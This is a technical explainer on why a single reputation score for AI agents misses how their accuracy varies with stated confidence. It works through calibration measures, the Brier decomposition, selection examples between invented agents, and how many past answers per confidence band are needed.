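# Why a single reputation score misses how an AI agent's reliability varies with its stated confidence

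## Reputation scores, stated confidence and calibration

A reputation score is a number that summarizes a source's past performance so that others can decide whether to rely on it again. Online marketplaces give sellers such scores, and systems that share work among AI agents have adopted the idea. An agent here is an AI model, with any tools around it, that answers tasks and can state how confident it is. A coordinator is the program or person that decides which agent's answer to use. The coordinator can use a reputation score as evidence about the agent in general and the agent's stated confidence as evidence about a particular answer.

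Suppose a coordinator sends one question to two agents, A and B, and gets different answers. Each agent has answered 200 earlier questions. A got 138 right and B got 148, so their trust scores are 0.69 and 0.74. On the new question, A reports 95% confidence and B reports 70%. If the coordinator chooses B for its higher trust score, it ignores the confidence each agent just reported. If it chooses A for its higher confidence, it assumes both reports are accurate, and it can't use the trust scores to check A's 95%. To check that, it needs to know how often A was right on earlier questions when it reported about 95% confidence.

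### How a flat score is made

A flat score is one number per agent, which the coordinator uses whatever confidence the agent states. The simplest is the share of past successes, s right answers out of n. It behaves badly on short records, since an agent with one right answer out of one gets a perfect score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a remedy for online trade. They treat the unknown success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 that starts out level and narrows as results come in. Its average after s successes in n cases is

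(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 8/10, or 0.8, compared with a plain share of 0.875. An agent with no record starts at 0.5, and one success raises its score only to 0.67. For A and B, with 200 answers each, the correction hardly matters (139/202 is still 0.69). Jøsang and Ismail also give less weight to old feedback and more to larger transactions. A score can therefore change every day and still be the same at every confidence level, because the agent's stated confidence is not an input.

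Other flat scores are not probabilities. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a scheme for file-sharing networks in which some users, or peers, hand out fake files. Each peer rates another by subtracting the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones. It sets negative results to zero and scales its ratings so that they add up to one. The algorithm then averages the ratings across the network, giving more weight to trusted raters, and repeats this until each peer has a stable global score. It also gives a little weight to a few peers trusted from the start, which keeps colluding groups from raising their own scores. In simulations, the scheme reduced the number of bad downloads even when up to 70% of peers conspired against it. But the scores are only relative, and Kamvar and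 colleagues acknowledge that two peers with equal scores might both be excellent or both be mediocre. A coordinator can use such scores to rank agents, but cannot compare them with a stated confidence of 95%.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, describe a single global score as the dominant approach for AI agents too. On AppWorld, a public benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, they found that the agent that was best at phone tasks was not the best at payments. They therefore make trust depend on the kind of task, but not on stated confidence. Scoring agents by skill, using evidence from related skills as well, did better only where agents differed a great deal, records for each skill were short and the skills were correlated. Elsewhere, the agent with the best overall record was hard to beat.

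### Stated confidence and how to grade it

Language models give several signals of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, behaviour such as hedging or refusing, and a figure the model states when asked. A coordinator often sees only the text, so it has to rely on the stated figure, which it can get by adding one line to the prompt. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, a paper on correcting agents' confidence as results arrive, asked models for a Python function and then for their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the solution was correct. Stated confidence is that number, read as the probability that the answer is right.

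Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, P(right | stated confidence = c) should equal c at every level c. The agent's reliability curve shows this probability at each level. Few answers share exactly the same stated confidence, so in practice one groups them into confidence bands. Here is an invented record for agent A.

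| Confidence band | Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 60 to 80% | 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 80 to 100% | 95% | 100 | 76 | 76% |

Agent A's answers are right 50% of the time when its stated confidence is 50%, 70% of the time when it is 70%, and only 76% of the time when it is 95%. Its most confident answers are its most accurate, but by a smaller margin than its stated confidence implies.

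The column of counts gives A's confidence mix, the share of its answers in each band: 20%, 30% and 50%. A plotted reliability curve doesn't show this mix. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned weather forecasters that a good match between forecast and outcome shows how useful the forecasts are only if one also knows how often the forecaster uses each band. Real mixes can be very uneven. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three small open models, and each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses.

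The usual one-number summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. A has no gap in its two lower bands and a gap of 19 points in the top one, which holds half its answers, so its ECE is 9.5 points. ECE depends partly on where one draws the bands, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this choice can change which of two methods scores better.

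ECE has a worse weakness for this purpose, because it does not measure whether stated confidence shows which answers are likelier to be right. An agent that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer is perfectly calibrated but gives no such information, as both Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues point out. For A, that would mean saying 69% every time, which is its flat score. Someone who graded by ECE alone would therefore prefer the flat score, with an error of zero, to A's own statements, with an error of 9.5 points.

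It leaves out discrimination, meaning how well higher confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With ties counted as half a win, A scores 0.61 and the constant 69% scores 0.5.

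The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, which the next section separates. A wrong answer stated at 95% scores 0.90, and a right one scores almost 0. Brier's original version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its values ran from 0 to 2 and were twice the modern ones. If A states its band's average confidence for each answer, it scores 0.222. Saying 69% every time would score 0.214, slightly better, because A's overclaiming in the top band raises its score by more than its discrimination lowers it. Treating A's 95% as 76% and leaving the rest unchanged would give 0.204.

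All of these measures evaluate one agent at a time, but a coordinator has to compare agents. Its main measure is therefore selection accuracy, the share of tasks on which the answer it chose is right. A related measure is pairwise resolution. Armstrong takes every pair of answers to the same task in which one is right and the other wrong, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half a win. Chance is 50%. Unlike AUROC, pairwise resolution can change when all of agent A's confidences are scaled down by the same factor. A's AUROC stays the same because the order of its answers has not changed, but its confidences fall relative to agent B's, so the winner of a comparison between them may change. The flat score also looks better when agents are compared, because it separates strong agents from weak ones even though it cannot separate one agent's good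 answers from its bad ones. In a very unequal pool, that may be most of what a coordinator needs.

### Three ways to use an agent's record

A coordinator with A's full record can turn it into a probability in several ways. One is the flat score, P(right | agent), which is 69% for A regardless of the confidence A states.

The single correction factor keeps the stated confidence but rescales it. The factor is the agent's overall accuracy divided by its average stated confidence, and each future confidence is multiplied by it. A's overall accuracy is 69% and its average confidence is 78.5%, so its factor is 0.69/0.785, or about 0.88.

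An agent's reliability curve gives the probability that the agent is right at each level of stated confidence, P(right | agent, stated confidence). For each answer, the coordinator looks up how often the agent was right when it previously stated about the same confidence.

| Estimate of A's chance of being right | A states 50% | A states 70% | A states 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat score | 69% | 69% | 69% |
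| Single correction factor | 44% | 62% | 84% |
| Reliability curve | 50% | 70% | 76% |

The factor lowers A's stated confidence in every band, although A overclaims in only one. A's 50% and 70% claims were already well calibrated and become too low, while the 95% claims remain too high.

Now the coordinator can go back to its choice. Let B have perfect calibration, so that its 70% means 70% and its correction factor is 1. The flat scores pick B, by 74% to 69%. The correction factor picks A, by 84% to 70%, and so does the reliability curve, by 76% to 70%. The flat score led the coordinator astray, and one extra number per agent was enough to put that right. Change a single detail, so that B says 80% instead of 70%. The factor still picks A, 84% against 80%, while the curve picks B, 80% against 76%. Only in this second case does the curve earn its keep over the factor, and here the flat score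 happens to pick B as well. (Two conflicting answers cannot both be right, so the true chances are lower than these figures once the agents disagree. If their errors are independent, the ranking stands.)

Armstrong gives EigenTrust as an example of a score for a whole participant and writes that such a score "can hide differences between confidence regions". The same agent may be reliable at moderate confidence and overstate its reliability at high confidence, as Agent A does by construction. The claim is only that this can happen, and it leaves open how many real agents resemble A and how often the difference changes a coordinator's choice. It also applies only to the flat score, so it does not show that a reliability curve is better than a single correction factor, which already responds to the agent's stated confidence. MARGIN follows the curve approach. It keeps a separate factor for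 each of three confidence bands and uses shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for a band with few answers toward the agent's overall figure.

*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) already fits a reliability curve for each agent and subject area. It uses isotonic regression, which allows any shape as long as the curve never falls as confidence rises. The curves predict the marks that another language model gives as a judge, so their accuracy is limited by the judge's.

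Older evidence suggests that a single number can correct much of a model's miscalibration. Guo and colleagues compared several corrections for image and text classifiers, including one that looks up the measured accuracy for each band of confidence. Temperature scaling, which uses one number to soften or sharpen all of a model's probabilities together, was often the most effective. Like a correction factor, it needs only one number, but it adjusts the probabilities nonlinearly instead of multiplying them.

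Brier's table of 85 rain forecasts illustrates the same point with real weather. It rained 7, 10, 29, 40 and 50% of the time, from the lowest band of forecast probability to the highest. A single flat rate for this forecaster would waste that information. However, multiplying the middle of each band (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%) by 0.57, a factor chosen to fit the data, gives about 6, 17, 29, 40 and 51%. Only the second band is off by more than about a point, and with 85 forecasts spread over five bands, that may well be chance.

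## What is lost by averaging over confidence levels

A flat score is an average of the agent's reliability curve. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of an agent's answers in each confidence band (its confidence mix), and a₁, a₂ and so on its accuracies in those bands. Then

flat score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

A single reputation score averages an agent's accuracy at each confidence level, weighted by how often the agent stated that level. The accuracies show how far to trust the agent at each level, but the weights depend largely on the questions it happened to get. A coordinator that keeps only the overall score can't tell whether a change in it came from the accuracies or the weights.

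Suppose two new agents, A and B, each state 60% on half of their answers and 90% on the other half. A is right 60% of the time when it states 60%, and 90% of the time when it states 90%. B is right 75% of the time in both cases. Both have a flat score of 75%. Now suppose A gets a run of tasks on which it states 60% four times out of five. If its accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, its flat score drops to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%. If it instead states 90% four times out of five, its flat score rises to 84%. B's flat score stays at 75% under any mix.

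A change of tasks can change the curve as well as the mix. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones.

### Choosing between A and B

Suppose A and B each answer every task and the coordinator has to use one of the answers. Suppose also that their reports are independent, and that each agent's chance of being right depends only on its own report. The four combinations of reports are then equally common. The last three columns give the chance that the chosen answer is right when a coin toss breaks ties.

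| A states | B states | A is right | B is right | Choose by flat score | Choose by higher stated confidence | Choose by the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Average | | | | 75% | 78.75% | 82.5% |

The two agents' flat scores are equal, so they don't help in choosing between the agents. Following the agent with the higher stated confidence gains 3.75 points, and using the curves gains another 3.75. A single correction factor for each agent doesn't improve on the raw confidences here, because both agents have an average stated confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 75%, which makes both factors 1.

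The whole gain comes from knowing that A's 60% answers are less reliable than B's 75% answers and that A's 90% answers are more reliable. The coordinator doesn't need a curve for B, because B's single score gives its accuracy at both confidence levels. It could keep detailed records only for agents whose accuracy changes with their confidence, but it would first have to find out which agents those are.

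### Correlated reports and correlated errors

Agents often find the same tasks hard, so treating their reports as independent is a simplification. If A and B always state the same confidence level, every comparison of raw confidence is a tie, and that method's accuracy falls back to 75%. Using the curves still gives 82.5%, but only because B's accuracy never varies, so the coordinator needs only A's report.

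When two agents both behave like A and their reports are independent, at least one states 90% on three quarters of the tasks. Choosing the more confident agent on each task gives an overall accuracy of 82.5%. If the two are always sure about the same tasks, their stated confidence never differs and selection accuracy is 75%. If they are always sure about different tasks, it is 90%. Conditioning on stated confidence can therefore add anywhere from 0 to 15 points for agents with the same curves and mixes.

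Correlated errors don't change which agent is the better choice in this kind of decision. Suppose that, given both reports, A is right with probability a and B with probability b. The difference a − b equals the chance that only A is right minus the chance that only B is right. If the agents tend to fail together, both chances shrink by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. The agent with the higher accuracy is still the better choice, even after the coordinator has seen that the two answers conflict.

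There is less room for improvement when A's and B's errors overlap. If they err independently, at least one of them is right on 93.75% of tasks. If their errors overlap as much as their accuracies allow, at least one is right on only 82.5%, and using the two curves to choose between them already achieves that.

Voting suffers much more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so a coordinator that simply used the model with the best flat score would have beaten the vote by about six points. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of that must be luck, since at least one of 15 guesses will often hit the right option.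 The gap between 90.5% and 98.4% is the most that better selection could add. Because a majority vote ignores stated confidence, the test doesn't show how much reliability curves would add.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows formally that if models make independent errors, the best team of k models consists of the k most accurate, which a flat score can identify. When errors are correlated, choosing the k most accurate models is no longer reliably best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Any method of selecting from a pool of strong models may therefore have less to gain than the pool's size suggests.

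Separate curves cannot handle the dependence that arises when one agent's report carries information about whether the other agent is right. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, constructs an extreme case with two experts who predict the same event. Each says only 25% or 75%, and each is calibrated, yet anyone who hears both knows the outcome for certain. This would happen if, for example, out of 16 cases, both said 25% in one, both said 75% in nine, and they differed in six, three each way, with the event happening exactly when they agreed. When the first expert said 25%, the event would happen in one case out of four, and when that expert said 75%, in nine out of twelve.

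A milder version could affect A and B. Suppose A's 60% answers are right 80% of the time when B also states 60%, but only 40% of the time when B states 90%. A's own curve hasn't changed, but A is now the better choice when both state 60%, and a coordinator that knew this would reach 83.75% accuracy instead of 82.5%. To discover it, the coordinator would need a separate record for each pair of stated confidence levels, which means four records here and 25 for two agents with five confidence bands each.

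### A better agent in every band with a worse flat score

The confidence mix can even reverse the order of two agents. Agents C and D have these records:

| Agent | High band | Low band | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 19 of 20 (95%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 71 of 100 (71%) |
| D | 68 of 80 (85%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 79 of 100 (79%) |

C is ten points more accurate in both bands, but D's flat score is eight points higher, because most of D's answers are in the high band and most of C's are in the low one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With half their answers in each band, C would score 80% and D 70%.

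C is not necessarily the better agent. If C and D answered the same 100 tasks, D outperformed C by eight correct answers, and a coordinator that could keep only one of them should keep D. The bands come from the agents' own statements, so the same task can be in D's high band and C's low band. D may have good reason to be sure about many tasks that C is unsure about. But if C got harder tasks than D, its lower flat score may reflect the assignment rather than its ability. The totals alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

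A coordinator that sees both reports can do better than always using D. If the reports are again independent, using D every time gives 79%. Choosing the agent in the higher band, with a coin toss for ties, gives 82.2%, and choosing by the curves gives 83.8%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using stated confidence, and the curves add only 1.6 points. Breaking ties by flat score instead of a coin toss lowers the result to 80.6%, because C is the better choice when both agents are in the same band, but D has the higher flat score.

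A reliability curve can mislead in the same way, since it is also an average over tasks. Budescu and Johnson (2011) give this warning about pooled calibration data in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*. They reanalysed two experiments in which people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball from various distances. In the second, 42 people took five shots from each of seven distances. Once Budescu and Johnson allowed for the distance and the player, stated confidence was no longer a statistically significant predictor of success. The curve that pooled all distances was clearly steeper than the curves for single distances, because people were more confident and scored more when they were close to the basket.

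The pooled curve is still useful when you can't see how far away the player is standing, because the player's confidence tells you something about the distance. But a coordinator that already knows how hard a task is may learn little from the agent's confidence, which seriously limits what conditioning can add.

### What one correction factor cannot repair

Agent E states 60% confidence on half of its answers and is right on 70% of them. It states 95% confidence on the other half and is right on 80% of those. Its average confidence is 77.5% and its accuracy is 75%, so it looks nearly calibrated, with an average overconfidence of 2.5 percentage points. Its correction factor, accuracy divided by average confidence, is 0.75/0.775, or about 0.97.

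| | E states 60% | E states 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Stated confidence after the factor | 58.1% | 91.9% |
| Remaining error | 11.9 points too low | 11.9 points too high |

The correction makes the overall average exactly right, but both parts of the average are still wrong by about 12 points. Before the correction, the errors were 10 points in one direction and 15 in the other, so the factor has only reduced E's ECE from 12.5 points to 11.9.

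This can lead the coordinator to choose the less accurate agent. When the rival has a constant accuracy of 85%, the coordinator chooses E because of its corrected confidence of 91.9%, but E is right only 80% of the time. When the rival's accuracy is 65%, the coordinator rejects E because of its corrected confidence of 58.1%, but E would have been right 70% of the time. Each of these choices lowers accuracy by five percentage points. When the rival's accuracy is 75%, the coordinator chooses correctly at both of E's confidence levels, despite the errors in the corrected figures.

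Temperature scaling would not help either, at least in its two-outcome form. Its one parameter moves 60% and 95% either both towards 50% or both away from it, but E's 60% should be raised and its 95% lowered. A straight line, which has two parameters, can do both: 52.9% + 0.286 × stated confidence turns 60% into 70% and 95% into 80%. E's record therefore counts against using a single factor, but a coordinator might need only a slightly richer correction, not a separate estimate for every confidence band.

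### How noise alone produces the pattern

E's record makes the agent look underconfident when its stated confidence is low and overconfident when it is high. Random error in the reports can produce most of this pattern without any such bias. The argument comes from research on people, where two sets of findings seemed to conflict. When researchers averaged people's probability judgments at each true probability, the judgments were too cautious. When they computed accuracy at each level of stated confidence, people were overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on whether they grouped the judgments by true probability or by stated confidence. They then reproduced both results with a model in which each report is a true judgment plus random error.

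Suppose agent A has a 60% chance of being right on half of its tasks and a 90% chance on the other half. Its internal estimate of which is which is perfect, but on one answer in five, at random, it reports the wrong level. Of the answers it states at 90%, four fifths really have a 90% chance of being right and one fifth have a 60% chance, so it is right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of them. It is right on 66% of the answers it states at 60%. A therefore looks overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%, but the two errors cancel, so its average overconfidence is zero and its correction factor is 1.

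Grouping tasks by A's true chance of success, instead of by its stated confidence, gives the opposite impression. On tasks where A's true chance is 90%, its average report is 84%, which makes A look too cautious. Neither result reveals a bias, since the underlying estimates were perfect. If the noise increases until A reports the wrong level half the time, its accuracy is 75% at both reported levels, the same as agent B's. B's underlying estimates could therefore be as good as A's, with the confidence levels reported at random.

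The ends of the scale add to the effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, consider quizzes with two possible answers, where confidence runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who is certain can only err downwards when stating their confidence, and someone who is guessing can only err upwards. This rotates the curve around a point near 75%, so answers stated at 50% are right more than half the time and answers stated at 100% are sometimes wrong. Juslin and colleagues fitted an error model to almost 40,000 responses from their laboratory, and it typically came within about three points of the observed curve. The good fit means that noise is enough to explain the curve, but it doesn't rule out a bias as well.

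This kind of noise can also be measured. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, people judged ambiguous sequences for which the researchers could calculate the ideal confidence. Individual reports scattered around that ideal with a standard deviation of 13.3 points. Reported confidence rose by only 0.78 points on average for each point of ideal confidence. The noise account predicts this caution when reported confidence is analyzed as a function of ideal confidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that similar distortions should appear in language models if the models' confidence is also a noisy signal of accuracy.

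Harvey (1997) objects that people who make the noise argument mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. That difference matters for a theory of the mind, but a coordinator sees only the stated figure and needs to know the accuracy at that figure, whether noise or bias is responsible for it. Noise also can't account for the 2.5 points by which E overclaims overall, because errors that average out to zero leave average confidence equal to average accuracy.

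The source of the error does matter if the coordinator changes how it asks. Suppose it starts asking the noisy version of A for its confidence three times per answer and takes the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about one time in ten, and A's curve moves from 66% and 84% to about 63% and 87%. The old curve is then out of date, even though the agent has not changed. If the errors came from a consistent bias instead, repeating the question would not correct them.

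### What averaging costs in the Brier score

A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates what a coordinator can repair in an agent's reports from what it can't. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the standard form:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

With cₖ for the confidence stated in band k, and f for the flat score, the three parts are:

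- calibration term = w₁(a₁ − c₁)² + w₂(a₂ − c₂)² + …
- resolution = w₁(a₁ − f)² + w₂(a₂ − f)² + …
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", although a larger value means worse calibration. Resolution measures how far the accuracies in the different confidence bands spread around the flat score. It differs from pairwise resolution, which compares two agents on the same task.

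For A, uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, the calibration term is zero, and resolution is 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.0225. If the coordinator uses the curve, the Brier score is 0.1875 − 0.0225 = 0.165. If it uses 75% for every answer, there is no resolution to subtract, so the Brier score is 0.1875. All four agents in the next table have a flat score of 75%, so using it gives each of them a Brier score of 0.1875.

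| Agent | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score of stated confidence | Brier score using the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1650 | 0.1650 |
| A with one report in five wrong | 0.0036 | 0.0081 | 0.1830 | 0.1794 |
| E | 0.0163 | 0.0025 | 0.2013 | 0.1850 |
| B | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.1875 |

Siegert gives a simple way to read these terms. The calibration term is how much the Brier score improves when we replace the stated confidences with the accuracies on the curve. Resolution is the further difference in Brier score between those accuracies and a constant forecast. Using a flat score in place of the curve therefore worsens the Brier score by exactly the resolution. The flat score is the curve's mean over the agent's mix of confidence levels, and the resolution is the curve's variance over the same mix.

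For agents B and E, the flat score beats their stated confidence. A coordinator that doesn't trust such agents' stated confidence and has no curve for them is right to use the flat score. For E, even a full curve improves on the flat score by only 0.0025.

Used as a forecast, a flat score has an ECE of zero, but it can't separate an agent's right answers from its wrong ones, which worsens its Brier score. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones is badly calibrated but still separates the days perfectly, so anyone with that forecaster's record could relabel the two forecasts as 100% and 0%.

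Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always repair calibration after the fact but cannot improve resolution. If you know that the noisy A is right 84% of the time when it reports 90%, you can correct those reports, but you still can't tell which of them were errors. Foster and Hart prove that the repair also works as results arrive. Replacing each forecast with the event's past frequency on occasions with the same forecast will, in the long run, lower the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration term. This holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. But the guarantee covers only the long-run Brier score and doesn't ensure that a coordinator will choose better among agents.

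The flat score regains some of its value when the coordinator looks at a whole pool of agents. The spread in accuracy across all agents and confidence levels is the variance of the flat scores between agents plus the average resolution within agents. Suppose half of the answers come from an agent with a flat score of 60% and half from one with 90%. The variance between them is 0.0225, as much as A's resolution. If each also has a resolution of 0.0025, like E, their flat scores capture 90% of the total spread, and conditioning on confidence can add only the remaining 10%.

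### Agents that no single number can rank

Choosing a better single score for each agent, such as the Brier score after recalibration, can't fully solve this problem, and a result in statistics shows why. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a forecaster by two functions, how often it makes each forecast and how often the event follows that forecast. These correspond to the confidence mix and the reliability curve. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if you could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first one's forecasts. The most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right, while the least refined always gives the event's overall frequency.

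After recalibration, A is more refined than the noisy A, which is more refined than B, since the only difference between them is noise. DeGroot proves that anyone who can consult just one of two calibrated experts should prefer the more refined one, whatever decision they have to make. However, many pairs of experts cannot be ranked by refinement.

Agent A cannot be ranked against agent F. F is calibrated and states 95% on a fifth of its answers and 70% on the rest, so its flat score is also 75%. If either agent is paired with a rival whose accuracy is the same on every task, the coordinator uses the rival unless the agent's curve shows a higher accuracy at its stated confidence.

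| Rival's accuracy | Choosing by flat score | Choosing with A's curve | Choosing with F's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 82.5% | 79% |
| 85% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 91% |

A is more useful than F when paired with an agent that is 75% reliable. The order changes when the other agent's reliability reaches about 87%. At 90%, F is more useful because it is sometimes sure enough to be worth choosing over a very good agent. A single score for each agent therefore can't rank A and F correctly in every pool they might join.

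A score such as Brier's ranks all calibrated forecasters. DeGroot and Fienberg show that whenever one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, any strictly proper score ranks the more refined one higher. A score is strictly proper if reporting your true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. For pairs like A and F, which refinement can't rank, the order depends on the score chosen. A has the better Brier score (0.165 against 0.1775, where lower is better), but a score that gives more weight to decisions near 90% could rank F first. DeGroot and Fienberg also prove that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, so the split isn't specific to the Brier score's squared errors. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends this result to forecasts of more than two possible outcomes.

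The ordering by refinement applies directly only to AI agents with equal flat scores, such as A and F. DeGroot and Fienberg's forecasters all predict the same rain, so the event has the same overall frequency for each of them. Agents instead predict whether their own answers are right, and their flat scores usually differ.

The table also shows that the benefit of a curve can fade quickly. With A, the benefit is 7.5 points when the rival's flat score equals A's own. It falls by half a point for each point of difference between the two scores and reaches zero at a difference of 15 points.

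### When a flat score loses nothing

The flat score's loss in selection accuracy is the average, over all combinations of reports, of the gap between the best available agent's accuracy and the accuracy of the agent with the highest flat score. That gap is never negative, so the loss is zero only if the gap is zero for every combination that occurs. In other words, the agent with the highest flat score must be at least as accurate at its stated confidence as every other agent is at its own. (If one agent's report carries information about another's accuracy, "accurate" has to mean accurate given all the reports.)

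Flat curves satisfy this condition. If an agent is equally accurate at all its confidence levels, as B is, its flat score equals its accuracy at each level. Agents that always state the same confidence also satisfy it, whether or not that confidence is well calibrated, because their curve has only one point, which is the flat score. But this is guaranteed only if every agent in the pool is one of these two types. A pool of A and B still loses 7.5 points, even though B's curve is flat.

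Curves can also rise steeply without changing the choice. If one agent is right 85% of the time in its low band and 95% in its high band, and another is right 60% and 80% of the time, the first is the better choice whatever confidence either states. For sloping curves to leave the choice unchanged when every combination of reports can occur, the lowest point on the best agent's curve must be at least as high as the highest point on any other agent's. Changes in the confidence mix then cannot alter the order of the flat scores either, because no mix can bring the best agent's average below its lowest band or raise another's above its highest.

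If only some combinations occur, the curves may overlap. Suppose C is 95% accurate in one confidence band and 65% in the other, while D is 85% and 55% accurate in those bands. If C and D always place a task in the same band, C is the better choice every time. Their confidence mixes are also identical, so C has the higher flat score and the reversal disappears.

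## How many past answers a score for each confidence level needs

The examples so far gave the coordinator each agent's true accuracy at every confidence level. A real coordinator has to estimate those accuracies from past answers, and the more confidence bands it uses, the fewer answers it has for each. If a band holds n answers and the agent's true accuracy there is a, the observed accuracy has a standard error, or typical distance from a, of

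√(a(1 − a) / n).

If an agent is right 80% of the time at a given confidence level, its accuracy measured from 20 answers at that level has a standard error of about 9 points. In two cases out of five, the measured accuracy will be 70% or less, or 90% or more. To tell an agent that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, the coordinator needs about 200 answers from each. That gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the agents are equally accurate.

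Choosing between the two agents takes less evidence. With 20 answers from each, the more accurate agent has the better record about four times in five, counting a tie as half. A wrong choice lowers accuracy by ten points, so the average loss is about two points. Agents with closer accuracies are harder to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one also lowers accuracy by less.

The number of estimates grows quickly, though. Twenty agents, ten skills and five confidence bands make 1,000 cells. If answers were spread evenly, the coordinator would need 20,000 graded answers to get 20 per cell, and 200,000 to get 200. It will need more in practice because models tend to report confidence near 100%, which leaves fewer answers for the other bands. A band that receives 5% of an agent's answers reaches 20 only after the agent has answered 400 questions. However, such a band also matters less, since the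 coordinator will seldom use it.

### Choosing the number of bands

Wide bands can hide differences in reliability, however long the record is. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time when it states 82% confidence and 95% of the time when it states 99%. A single band from 80 to 100% gives both kinds of answer the same score. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that merging confidence levels this way can only reduce how much of the true calibration error is visible, because opposite errors within a band cancel.

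Chance can inflate the measured error when there are few answers. Khan and Misri simulated this in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a tutorial on a model that picks from a list of options and gives each a probability. With only 25 answers, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an expected calibration error above 19.5 points in one run out of twenty. With 681 answers, that threshold fell to about 5 points. A coordinator that splits a short record into many confidence levels can therefore mistake a well-calibrated agent for a miscalibrated one.

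The best number of confidence bands grows slowly with the number of past answers. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the total error of binning, which is lowest when the number of bands grows as the cube root of the number of answers. The error then shrinks only as the inverse of that cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many answers and twice as many bands. It shrinks this slowly because binning doesn't make use of the smoothness of a curve.

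One can also work out when splitting a record starts to beat the flat score. In Brier terms, the flat score gives up the agent's resolution (the variance of its accuracy across bands), while separate bands add a sampling error for each band. Allowing for the flat score's own sampling error, separate bands give the better forecasts once the total number of answers exceeds

(sum of a(1 − a) over the bands − f(1 − f)) / resolution,

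where f is the flat score. The next table applies this to agents from the previous section, all with a flat score of 75%. It assumes equally used bands and the same resolution in both columns.

| Agent | Resolution | Answers needed with two bands | Answers needed with five bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right 60% and 90% of the time) | 0.0225 | 6 | 28 |
| A with one report in five wrong (66% and 84%) | 0.0081 | 21 | 88 |
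| E (70% and 80%) | 0.0025 | 73 | 295 |
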